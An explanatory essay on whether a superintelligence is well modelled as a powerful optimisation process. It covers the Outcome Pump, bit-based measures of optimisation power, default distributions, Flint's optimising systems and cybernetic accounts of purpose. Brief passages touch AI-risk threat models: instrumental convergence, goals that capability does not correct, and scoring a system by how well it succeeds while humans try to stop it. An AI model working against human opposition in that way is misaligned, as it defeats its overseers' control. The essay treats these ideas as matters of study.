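# Superintelligence as a powerful optimisation process: what the model explains and what it leaves out

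## What the claim says and how to judge it

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition describes how well a superintelligence would think, but not what it would do. Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI fill that gap by modelling a superintelligence as a very powerful *optimisation process*, something that moves the world into states that rank high in some ordering and would be improbable without it. The model comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its critics reply that much of what shapes the future has no target. Judging this dispute requires knowing what the model predicts and for which systems.

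Chess illustrates the basic terms. A *state* is a complete description of a system and its surroundings at one moment, or of the part that matters, such as the position on the board and whose turn it is. A *history* is the whole sequence of states and actions, such as the record of a game. A *policy* is a rule that says what a system does in each situation, such as a table with a move for every possible position. A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes, such as a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. The *target* is the top of that ordering. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, and the numbers contain information that a ranking lacks. If a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, the player is indifferent between a certain draw and an even gamble on winning or losing. If a draw counts 0.8 instead, she declines the gamble, although her ranking is the same.

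### Three cases and one idea

Yudkowsky told how he reached the idea in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a blog post of September 2008. In 2002 he had been writing a book chapter on how natural selection produced human intelligence, and he thought of the two as opposites. Selection is blind and plays everything out in reality, while a person looks ahead and tries plans in imagination. A third case came from a science-fiction story he was working on, whose plot involved a physical effect that narrowly constrained which outcomes could occur, with neither thought nor evolution behind it. Two cases had looked like a dichotomy; three made him look for what they shared. His answer was a process that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". (The insight is older than the post, since he was using the phrase "optimization process" by 2004. Whether natural selection has a target in the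 required sense is disputed.)

The device in the story was something like the Outcome Pump, which Yudkowsky had already described in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). The Pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the outcome is set to heads, a tossed coin will land heads. The user can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset. Suppose the machine resets 99 per cent of the futures in which the coin lands heads and 1 per cent of those in which it lands tails. Of 200 tosses, about 100 land heads and 100 land tails, and about one of the heads and 99 of the tails survive the resets. The odds of tails go from 1:1 to 99:1.

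In the essay's main example, a man in a wheelchair uses the Pump to get his mother out of a burning building. He makes a reset less likely the further she is from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which fits his setting very well. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky meant the story as a lesson about how much detail human values contain, and in a 2024 note he stressed that the example does not concern an AI. The Pump also matters for the concept of optimisation, because it has no beliefs and compares no plans, yet anyone who knows its setting can predict much about the outcome.

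This also explains why Yudkowsky and others offered a replacement for the term "AI". In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal for what a safe AI should aim at, Yudkowsky (2004) remarked that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate than "Artificial Intelligence" or "superintelligence". Davis, Grognor and greenrd explain in *Really Powerful Optimization Process*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, that the usual term has anthropomorphic connotations, but a device that is not sentient or humanlike could still affect the future drastically and precisely. Yudkowsky thinks the word "goal" causes similar trouble. Once people picture an agent that wants something, they begin to ask whether it will be wise enough to choose better goals, or will realise that its programmers meant something else, which nobody is tempted to ask about an Outcome Pump.

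However, calling the system a non-sentient process does not settle how to build it, or answer an early objection to the 2004 proposal. *SIAI CV critique* argued that the proposal relied on a mature superintelligence to discover the right values without specifying which values would motivate the system while it developed.

### Prediction and steering

The current version of the model appears in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They define intelligence by the work it does, as one might define an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster in a wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but both turn other forms of energy into motion. They divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. For example, the stock market predicts in the narrow domain of short-term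 share prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers on a chessboard.

Prediction has an objective standard, and the supplement uses a scoring problem to explain why. Suppose an AI's reward is the probability it gave to whatever turned out to be true, and it thinks one of two answers has an 80 per cent chance. If it reports 80 and 20 per cent, its average reward is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (The supplement prints 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) If it claims certainty, its average reward is 0.8, so the rule rewards overconfidence. Scoring by the logarithm of the probability removes this incentive because, with a true chance *p* and a reported chance *q*, the average score *p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*) is highest when *q* equals *p*. Logarithms also add up, so a forecast of "blue and dry" weather gets the same total score whether it counts as one question or two. Since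 there is one reality to check against, two good predictors with the same information tend towards the same predictions.

Steering has no such standard for where to go. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled. Some steering skills apply to many destinations, so a driving instructor can teach people who will drive to different places, but Yudkowsky and Soares call the destination itself a free parameter. Much of their case for danger depends on this difference between prediction and steering. More computing power and data tend to correct an AI's predictions, but do not by themselves correct its goals.

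Proponents support the claim with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Suppose someone choosing between gambles with known odds can compare any two of them, and her preferences never run in a circle. Suppose also that mixing the same third gamble into both options never reverses her choice, and that no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it cannot be outweighed. Then we can assign each outcome a number such that she always picks the gamble with the higher average. Those numbers are her utility function.

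Yudkowsky and Soares make a broader claim, that anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by probabilistic beliefs plus a utility function. In their example, Aesop's fox leaps for the grapes, fails, and declares them sour. If he later refuses to pay a rabbit a pittance to fetch them, he has either wasted energy by jumping or passed up a cheap meal. This claim goes further than von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which takes the odds as given, so the part about beliefs needs other results of the same family. The theorem also doesn't describe what goes on inside the chooser. Whether pressure towards efficiency pushes real systems to satisfy the theorem's conditions is a separate dispute.

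### Three claims that travel together

Discussions of the model tend to slide between three claims, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

The *predictability claim* is that one can predict a system's effects from its target. Yudkowsky's example in *Optimization* (2008) is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. It is far easier for an opponent to predict that Deep Blue will win than to predict its moves or the final position. In billiards, by contrast, predicting where the balls will stop after a shot normally requires working through all the collisions.

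The *search claim* is that the system internally looks for ways to reach its target and selects among them. Yudkowsky defended this in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) for an "Oracle" AI that only answers questions, the case that seems least like steering. Superintelligent answers are a tiny fraction of possible outputs. He argued that to produce them, the system must decide what to learn, how to think and how to improve its own code, which requires goals. *If Anyone Builds It* makes a related argument about prediction. Good physics requires experiments, and an experimenter who discovers halfway through that the apparatus needs stronger magnets has to change the plan.

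These arguments are persuasive, especially for questions unlike any that came before. But improbable output does not show when the optimisation took place. As Yudkowsky himself points out, a Toyota Corolla is an extremely improbable arrangement of some 10²⁹ atoms. Its designers searched for that arrangement, and the car itself does no searching. Some of an Oracle's answers might likewise come from optimisation that finished before anyone asked the question. The Outcome Pump shows a similar gap between what a system produces and what happens inside it, because its effects follow from its setting although nothing in it deliberates.

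The last claim, the *sufficiency claim*, is that nothing besides optimisation is needed to steer the future. Few people state it outright. The nearest thing is a sentence in *Optimization*, where Yudkowsky calls a powerful optimisation process "necessary and sufficient" for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. He argues that if a machine outputs a sequence of actions that kills everyone, it is no comfort that the machine was "not really intelligent", and that a machine with very little power to steer can do neither much harm nor much good. This is persuasive about what to call the machine, but it does not establish that large effects on the future must come from something with a target. One of his replies under the post shows the difficulty. A reader asked how to credit a car-maker whose results depend on the society around him, and Yudkowsky answered that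 this was one reason he wrote "process" rather than "optimizer", because a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science. He did not supply a preference ordering for either of these, and whether they have one is a separate question.

### When the description pays

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) sets a demanding test for when to use the model at all. The test borrows from the minimum-message-length version of Occam's razor, which prefers the theory that gives the shortest total message, counting both the theory and the data encoded with its help. Suppose a record of events takes *L* bits to send without mentioning any target. A second message names a target and a power (how small a target the process can hit, which Yudkowsky also measures in bits), then gives only the details these leave open. If the second message is not shorter than *L* bits in total, treating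 the events as the work of an optimisation process has no predictive benefit.

His coin example shows how the test can count against an explanation. Thirty tosses give a random-looking string, and someone suggests that a hidden mind wanted exactly that string. Specifying the target takes 30 bits, as many as sending the tosses themselves, and the hypothesis of a mind takes additional bits, so the explanation is longer than the data it explains.

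A shorter message is not enough to justify calling a system an optimiser. If a coin always lands heads, "the coin wants to land heads" compresses the record, but "the coin always lands heads" does so without attributing a desire to the coin. Yudkowsky therefore adds a second condition, that no better description makes talk of optimisation unnecessary. He writes that the model works best when people can disturb a system so that they can no longer predict its intermediate steps but can still predict a narrow final result. For example, changing the opening or setting a trap makes Deep Blue's moves unpredictable but doesn't change the result.

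Yudkowsky presents this as a criterion for taking the *intentional stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, instead of working from its physics or design. Yudkowsky's version keeps only a target and a power, and adds the accounting needed to apply the test. The result also depends on the observer. He notes that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need the stance towards human beings, since it could model their brains like the moving parts of a machine. Passing the test therefore gives some observer a reason to accept the predictability claim about a system, but the search claim needs evidence about the system's internal workings.

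In the first comment under *Optimization*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that without a narrow enough prior over possible preferences, one might explain any behaviour as the optimisation of some preference. Yudkowsky replied that in the useful cases, the target of optimisation stays the same for longer than it takes to observe, and that things of the same class often have similar targets. An observer uses some of the evidence to infer the target and some to infer the optimisation power, and the benefit is whatever the two then predict. Yudkowsky also said that if gene variant A displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A, the changes do not count as optimisation because they follow no consistent ranking.

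Nobody has a record of a superintelligence's behaviour from which to infer its target, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say the target could be almost anything. The model can therefore only make predictions that hold across nearly all targets. Those depend on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that very different final goals favour the same intermediate aims, such as keeping options open. Yudkowsky gives the example of alien machinery with superconducting cables. An engineer could recognise the cables as a superb solution to the problem of moving electricity without any idea what the electricity was for. Predictions of this kind are real, but much less specific than "Deep Blue will win".

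Readers objected early on that the model describes only some possible minds. In a comment on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, someone posting as Roko accepted that any intelligent agent sometimes acts to bring about a certain kind of future. But he argued that an agent with a fixed utility function that it always maximises is something much more specific, and said he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become one. Yudkowsky largely conceded the point about existing minds, answering that not all minds are good optimisers and that humans in particular are "hacks". He had already written in a June 2004 mailing-list message that humans are not expected utility maximisers. He did not concede that this made the idea less important.

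Asked for an example of a mind that maximises nothing, Roko described a toy universe with two states, A and B, and a program that alternates between them forever. A preference for one state over the other can't explain this behaviour. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested a utility of 1 for alternating and 0 for everything else. Roko replied that he had meant utility over states, and that if utility can be defined over whole histories, every agent trivially maximises something. Another commenter pointed out that standard treatments do use histories, because a pleasure takes time and no single instant contains it. By the message-length test, though, Legg's utility function doesn't help in this case, because "it prefers to alternate" is no shorter than "it alternates".

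## Measuring how small a target is hit

### From counting outcomes to bits

Calling a superintelligence a *very strong* optimisation process implies that strength comes in amounts. Yudkowsky proposed a unit for it in *Measuring Optimization Power*. His measure needs a preference ordering and a way to say how large a set of outcomes is, which in simple cases just means counting. Take the outcome that the process achieved, count it together with every outcome that ranks as high or higher, and divide by the number of possible outcomes. The *optimisation power* is minus the base-two logarithm of that share:

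power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

If the process achieves the second best of eight outcomes, two of the eight are at least as good, so the share is 1/4 and the power is 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst. Each additional bit halves the share. Yudkowsky takes the logarithm because the raw fractions soon become unmanageable. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to match Shakespeare.

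An outcome scores lower when other outcomes are equally good. Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) gives the example of three coins, where more heads are better. Three heads score 3 bits, but two heads score only 1 bit, because four of the eight possible sequences contain at least two heads. With a hundred coins, all heads scores 100 bits and 99 heads scores about 93.

The bits measure improbability, not importance. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and whose current setting is unknown. Forcing it to the right setting counts as one bit of optimisation. The second law of thermodynamics requires one bit of disorder to go somewhere else, such as into a photon of waste heat, but nobody minds what happens to the photon, so the world has become more orderly relative to the preference ordering. If we cared about every particle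 as much as about the switch, he argues, the second law would rule out optimisation.

### The default distribution

Counting treats all outcomes as equally likely in the absence of an optimiser, which they rarely are. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) instead uses a *default distribution*, which gives the probability of each outcome if the supposed optimiser were absent or took some standard action. The power of an outcome is minus the logarithm of the default probability of doing at least this well. In the earlier example, achieving the second best of eight outcomes was worth 2 bits. If the default probability of getting one of the top two is about half, it is worth only 1 bit, and if that probability is 1 in 32, it is worth 5.

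An action can lead to various outcomes, so its power is defined as the average of their scores, weighted by the probability that the action produces each one. Suppose eight outcomes are equally likely by default, and an action has a 50% chance of producing the best (3 bits) and a 50% chance of producing the fourth best (1 bit). Its expected power is 2 bits.

This average has an odd zero point. An "action" that leaves all eight outcomes equally likely has an expected power of about 1.09 bits, because the worst outcome scores zero and every other outcome scores more. Altair noticed a similar oddity and prefers what he calls relative optimisation, the difference between the scores of two states. Moving from the second best of eight states to the best then scores 1 bit, moving back scores −1, and staying in the same state scores 0.

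The choice of default can matter far more than anything the optimiser does. Suppose a building has 100 doors and a single switch that opens or closes all of them together. Someone wants every door open and regards all other patterns as equally bad. She sets the switch to "open". Her score depends on what we think would have happened without her:

| Default | Chance of "all open" by default | Score |
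|---|---|---|
| Every pattern of open and closed doors is equally likely | 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 bits |
| The switch is usually left on "closed" | 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits |
| The switch is equally likely to be in either position | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| The switch is already on "open" | certain | 0 bits |

A figure in bits is meaningful only relative to a stated baseline. In the top row, 99 of the 100 bits come from the electrician's wiring, which reduced 2¹⁰⁰ patterns to two. The person at the switch only chose between those two. Under the same baseline, someone who sets the switch by tossing a coin has an expected power of 50 bits without aiming at anything. To measure what the person at the switch contributed, it is much more sensible to use a baseline in which both switch positions are equally likely. But 100 bits is the correct figure for how remarkable it is that 100 doors are open at once.

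Altair makes the same point about a rocket that carries samples from another planet back to Earth. An observer could compare the samples' arrival with every place they could be in the volume of space that contains both planets, or could take the fuel as given and compare the arrival only with the orbits that this much energy allows. Altair's draft concludes that there isn't always an objective baseline, and that the more an observer assumes about a system, the less surprising its results become.

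"Without the optimiser" is also hard to specify. In *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, a 2012 post, Altair asked whether it means that the optimiser's matter is gone, that the matter is there but does nothing, or that the process never existed. We can roughly imagine the answer for an AI in a sealed box, but it is much less clear for evolution or a forest fire.

A commenter suggested replacing the optimiser's output with random noise. If an AI acts only through a one-gigabit network connection, every possible signal gets the same probability, and the futures that follow from those signals form the default. This separates skill from physical power, so a paralysed person doesn't score lower just because they can't raise an arm. Altair replied that random output can be very destructive. A car with random controls jerks around and hits things, while a car with no driver stays where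 it is, so a parked car would seem carefully driven when measured against random controls.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, raised a related problem the same year. A complete state of the world includes the optimiser, so no state with the optimiser is identical to one without it. The comparison therefore has to use a coarser description that leaves the optimiser out, and somebody has to decide what else to leave out.

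### Trying to use utilities

A ranking also discards information about how much better one outcome is than another. In Armstrong's example with eight equally likely outcomes, an even gamble between the best and the fourth best scores 2 bits, the same as getting the second best for certain, whatever the outcomes are worth. If the best is worth ten trillion and the others are worth single digits, the gamble is vastly better. If the second best is also worth almost ten trillion, getting it for certain is far better.

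If we build the measure from a utility function instead, we have to allow for the fact that utilities have no fixed scale. Multiplying them all by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, changes none of the agent's choices, so it should not change the measure either. Altair's 2012 proposal does not meet this requirement, because it divides the rate at which expected utility changes by the absolute size of expected utility. A rise from 1 to 2 then counts as a gain of 100 per cent, but if we add 99 to every utility, the same improvement becomes a rise from 100 to 101 and counts as 1 per cent.

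MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried measuring each outcome's utility from that of the worst outcome. Their score depends on the fraction of the default expected utility, measured this way, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose four outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3. The best contributes 3 out of a total of 6, so achieving it scores 1 bit, and rescaling the utilities doesn't change this. Adding a fifth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening changes the contributions of the original four to 1,000, 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003. The best now contributes about a quarter of the total, so achieving it scores almost 2 bits.

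Adding an outcome that cannot happen has nearly doubled the score, which is reason enough to reject the measure. The two authors write that such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low, but by their definition it raises the score towards what the ranking alone would give, so that the utilities stop mattering. The measure also mishandles the case that motivated it. The authors wanted the second best of three outcomes to score higher when it is nearly as good as the best, but it always scores zero because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total.

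John Wentworth showed in 2021 that maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising expected description length. An efficient code gives short strings to probable things, as Morse code gives a single dot to the letter E. If a model of the world gives an outcome the probability *q*, the ideal string for it has −log₂ *q* bits. If *q* is proportional to 2 to the power of the outcome's utility, better outcomes are more probable and have shorter strings. For three outcomes with utilities 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the strings take about 0.8, 1.8 and 2.8 bits. Each unit of utility shortens the string by one bit, so an agent that maximises expected utility also minimises the expected number of bits needed to describe the world in this code.

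The expected length of the description is the sum of how uncertain the outcome is and how far its distribution differs from the model. When the uncertainty is fixed, the agent is just making the world resemble the model. That is an interesting way to think about goals, but it doesn't measure the strength of optimisation. Multiplying the three utilities by ten leaves the preferences unchanged, but the strings then differ by 10 bits instead of 1. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* notes that the number of extra bits equals the number of extra units of expected utility, so the score depends on the choice of scale.

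In a sequel that August, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote down what a good measure should satisfy:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities make only small changes to the score.
2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing.
3. Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing.
4. An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
5. An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
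6. A random mixture of two actions scores the corresponding average of their scores.

They added an informal condition, that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". Above all, it should not just repeat expected utility.

They then proved that the six formal conditions force it to do that. Condition 6 requires the score to be an average of numbers attached to outcomes. Condition 5 requires those numbers to rank every gamble as the utility function does, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem says that two sets of numbers with this property differ only in scale and zero point. Condition 4 puts the zero at the default expected utility. This leaves only the scale to choose, for example the utility difference between two reference outcomes. The result is slightly weaker than an impossibility theorem, since some measures meet all six conditions, and they allow that some cleverly chosen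 scale might be interesting. They call the result moderately strong evidence against it.

Yudkowsky's measure violates conditions 1, 4 and 5. The violation of condition 5 is the most awkward. Suppose there are three outcomes, equally likely by default, with utilities 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the middle outcome, for an expected utility of 3. Another has an even chance of the best and the worst, for an expected utility of 2. The safe action has a power of about 0.58 bits and the gamble about 0.79, so ranking agents by bits would place an agent that gambles above one that achieves a higher expected utility.

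The sequel also reports a proposal by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant that drops condition 6. It starts with a measure of how much an action disturbs the default distribution, for better or worse. The action's score is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as high an expected utility, so any disturbance beyond that minimum doesn't raise the score. The version in the sequel measures disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. In this version, an action that guarantees the best outcome has an infinite score whenever something worse was possible by default. This makes the score a poor guide to very strong optimisers, which are the ones people most want to measure.

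Altair thinks the search for a utility-based measure is a mistake. An agent needs utilities to choose between, say, a 70 per cent chance of a good outcome and a 60 per cent chance of a better one. Natural selection never makes such a choice, and neither does gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce their errors. In his view, optimisation in general only requires a state to move up an ordering. I think he is right that this is the better concept for processes that don't weigh up gambles, but it has drawbacks. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that ranks are hard to add up over the steps of a history.

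The same post calls the obvious remedy, numbering the states from the bottom up and adding the numbers, an unjustified hack. MacDermott later changed the question to how goal-directed a system is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines a measure of goal-directedness towards either a known utility function or any of a class of them.

### Objections to counting bits

Armstrong objected in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) that the measure shows how hard a solution is to find, but not how good it is. A one-in-a-million solution scores 19.9 bits whatever it achieves. He wrote that an AI is not one to fear if its plan is ten thousand bits harder to find than the best human plan but only slightly better. Commenters answered that this is a property of the problem being solved. If half of all solutions already achieve 99 per cent of the possible value, another hundred bits can add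 at most the last 1 per cent. The commenters are right, but they concede that a large number of bits does not imply a large effect, which is what matters for arguments about danger.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* described two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. They are equally easy to press, but if we count all possible worlds, pressing the first scores vastly higher. Similarly, getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A better default distribution helps because it can account for the buttons and the local restaurants. The commenter replied that working out the right default is then "the entire problem", because it requires knowing which things are hard to achieve, which is close to what we were trying to measure.

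Others worried that the measure depends on ignorance. Someone who wrote an algorithm knows where it will end up, so its success doesn't surprise her, and it would seem to stop being an optimiser once she understands it. The best reply was the example of a robot that tidies a room. The owner thinks the room would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot. By tidying it, the robot scores 11 bits, even if he knows every line of its code. The score rises if he becomes more certain that the room would otherwise have stayed messy. Instead of imagining the room without the robot, he could set up the same mess twice and leave the robot out once.

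This answers the objection for robots, but the owner had to know which object was the robot before he could leave it out. The measure is therefore much less useful for finding an optimiser in an unfamiliar system than for scoring one that someone has already identified.

Using the measure as evidence of an optimiser also raises a statistical problem. Yudkowsky says that highly optimised events are strong evidence for an optimisation process, and that the number of bits can be used directly in Bayesian updating. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that this resembles a common mistake with p-values, because it considers how improbable the result is without an optimiser but not how probable it is with one. If any optimiser in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that none was at work, even though a result that good would occur by chance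 only once in 1,024 tries.

The remaining objections are that bits confuse skill with other things. Robin Hanson asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth and power, which also let people achieve improbable goals. Armstrong noted that by this measure an idiot king outranks a brilliant peasant. He didn't think this was a defect, because the measure is supposed to show what a system can do in its actual position. He was more troubled by a machine that has to print the smallest number it can. It prints 0, which scores about 33 bits if its printer has room for ten digits and about 66 if it has room for twenty, although the task is no harder.

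The score also leaves out how much effort a problem takes to solve. A commenter on Armstrong's post compared subtraction with the satisfiability problem, which asks for values that make a logical formula true and has no known efficient general method. If the problems are set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, a pocket calculator gets the same score as a machine that would transform computer science. Another critic objected that exhaustive search, which tries every option in turn, gets the highest possible score. Armstrong replied that the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and deadlines, and that a system still searching when time runs out has achieved nothing.

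Yudkowsky accepts that effort is a separate quantity. He writes that how impressive a solution seems depends on how people search and what they find obvious, so measuring impressiveness is more complicated than counting bits. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, only had to write the program once, although it has to optimise each game separately. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which brings in both resources and range, and he never equated it with bits in a single domain. The terms are still unsettled. The research group Dovetail reserves "optimization power" for optimisation per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics.

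### What "very strong" can mean

The strength of an optimiser can be measured only against an ordering of outcomes and a default. Given both, the claim that a superintelligence would be a very strong optimiser means that the world would end up so high in the ordering that it would almost never have got there under the default. That is a substantive claim because it could be false.

The task limits how many bits a system can score, however capable the system is. If its favourite outcome would have happened half the time anyway, it can never score more than 1 bit. Two identical systems will score differently if one is given an easy task and the other an impossible one. Bits from independent tasks also add up, so a machine that solves a 3-bit puzzle a hundred times scores 300 bits without getting any better at puzzles. For these reasons, a bit count can't put all minds on one scale with humans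 near the bottom and a superintelligence at the top. It works best for comparing systems with the same target, the same default and similar resources.

When people call a superintelligence very strong, they usually mean that it would reach improbable outcomes for a wide range of targets and in many environments. A score for one outcome can't establish this, just as winning at chess doesn't show that the winner can run a factory.

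They also tend to mean that it would succeed even if people tried to stop it. Armstrong suggested measuring this separately, by finding how high a system gets in its ordering while humans oppose it and comparing that with its unopposed score. A system with nearly unachievable goals would score low both times, but if the two scores were close, opposition would be making little difference. Two systems can have the same unopposed score even if one of them fails as soon as somebody interferes, so telling them apart requires testing them under interference.

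## Telling an optimising system from one that merely settles

In 2020 Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, defined an optimising system as one that tends to move into a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of states, even when something disturbs it along the way. Unlike Yudkowsky's measure, which is based on how improbable a result was, Flint's definition covers what the system would do from other starting points. An observer can therefore test whether a system meets the definition by disturbing it and checking whether it still reaches the target states.

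A ball in a bowl shows the four parts. The *configuration space* contains every state the system can be in, here every position and speed of the ball. The target is the ball at rest at the bottom. The *basin of attraction* is the set of states from which the ball gets there, here anywhere inside the rim, provided it isn't moving fast enough to fly out. The fourth part is that the ball still ends up at the bottom if someone flicks it while it is rolling. This condition adds less than it seems to because, as a reader pointed out to Flint, a flick that leaves the ball inside the basin just gives it a new starting point, from which it reaches the target by definition. The important properties are the size of the basin and the number of directions in which one can push the system without leaving it. The ball tolerates changes in its position and speed but not in its shape, since a cube would not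 roll down.

Flint also gives the example of a program that finds the square root of 2 by minimising (x² − 2)². At each step it computes the slope of this function, 4x(x² − 2), and moves its estimate a little way downhill. With steps of 0.05 times the slope, an estimate of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410, on its way to 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate with 1.7 while the program is running, the next step takes it to 1.397 and it converges as before. Most programs would crash or print a wrong answer if someone overwrote an important variable. The basin for √2 does not include every starting number, although Flint writes that any will do. With the same step size, an estimate of 3 goes to −1.2 and then settles on the negative root, and an estimate of 10 leads to larger and larger steps that never settle.

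His other examples are physical. In one, a tree grows in a sealed cube of soil and air, 100 metres on each side. The target is every arrangement of atoms that contains the full-sized tree, whichever way its branches fork. The basin is every arrangement that contains a living tree, including one with only a seed in the ground. If someone cuts the tree down at the base of the trunk, it sprouts again. In another example, builders live in a closed chamber with food, lighting, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a wall overnight, they rebuild it the next day. The system fails only if a disturbance leaves no builders or no usable materials.

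Flint contrasts these with a satellite, which stays in its new orbit after a nudge, and with moving billiard balls, which come to rest somewhere else if anyone touches one of them.

The definition allows for degrees. A ball rolling down a valley will stop if someone puts a barrier in its way, but a capable robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom will lift it over. The system with the robot is more robust because it can recover from more kinds of disturbance. It is also easier to redirect, a property Flint calls *retargetability*. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the top of the hill instead, while no microscopic change to a plain ball and valley would do that. A tree is somewhere in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the DNA in all its cells at once.

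### Why the boundary goes around everything

Flint applies his definition to a whole closed system, not to an agent inside it, partly because many systems have no part that does the optimising. Natural selection shaped the tree's seed, but it is not in the sealed cube and does not drive this tree's growth. The tree's DNA is also hard to single out as the optimiser, because every cell has its own copy, damage to one copy hardly matters, and DNA makes nothing without the rest of the cell. Flint compares looking for the tree's optimiser to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

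The search for an optimiser goes wrong even when there is an obvious agent. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Daniel Filan observed that he would have much less money in the bank without his liver, and that it is hard to think of anything his liver could do to leave him with much more. If an optimiser is whatever makes some quantity much higher than it would otherwise be, his liver is optimising his bank balance, which is absurd. Flint answers that Filan and the economy around him form an optimising system, that the liver is a necessary part of it, and that there is no further question of whether the liver is an optimiser.

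Drawing the boundary around everything also prevents an observer from leaving out disturbances that the system may not withstand. A robot moving a vase can still finish the task if someone shifts the vase or the furniture, but cutting one of its wires may disable it. If we draw the boundary around the vase and treat the robot as an outside force, we miss that weakness.

However, Flint's definition does not specify whose target the system moves towards. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that it leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent and which is the environment. Flint suggested looking for the parts through which one can redirect the system, but they reply that changing almost any part will change the outcome. A reader of Flint's proposal noticed that changes that come before the decision redirect the system more easily than changes that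 come after it. For example, one can retarget a heating system by turning the dial, or by tampering with the sensor so that it reports a lower temperature, but it is harder to do so by interfering with the heater. This pattern may help locate where the decision happens, though it falls well short of a definition.

### Purpose as feedback

The idea that a system's goals can be inferred from how it recovers from disturbance is much older than AI safety. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow set out to make purpose respectable again in science. Andrew Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that their essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

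Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued that not all machines are purposeful. Engineers design a roulette wheel precisely to have no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it doesn't move towards any final condition. In a torpedo that seeks its target, purpose is part of how the machine works. They explained the difference by *negative feedback*, in which the distance remaining to the goal controls what the machine does next. Feedback can also go wrong. If a machine following a light corrects too hard each time it overshoots, it will swing ever more widely and miss. They saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more as they bring a glass of water to their lips.

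They classified behaviour by the relation between an object's inputs and outputs, which doesn't require looking inside the object, and they thought the same classification would work for animals and machines. They conceded that their definition of purpose was vague.

In 1950 Gerd Sommerhoff offered a more exact account, which he called *directive correlation*. An example is a gun that automatically follows an aircraft. The aircraft's earlier course affects both where the aircraft will be and where the gun points. For each course within some range, the gun's aim matches the aircraft's position and the shell hits, but the aim for one course would miss an aircraft on another. The behaviour is directed at a hit because the system produces the right match across a range of circumstances. A single hit would not be enough to show this, since a gun fixed in place might also hit an aircraft that happened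 to fly past.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel reduced goal-directedness to two properties. *Plasticity* means that a system reaches the same end from many different starting points, and *persistence* means that it returns to its course after a disturbance. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, trace both to Nagel and Sommerhoff. These properties are very close to Flint's basin and recovery from disturbance, and neither requires a mind. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) applies them to a beetle that finds its way by polarised light, and argues that such a system can be goal-directed without any intention.

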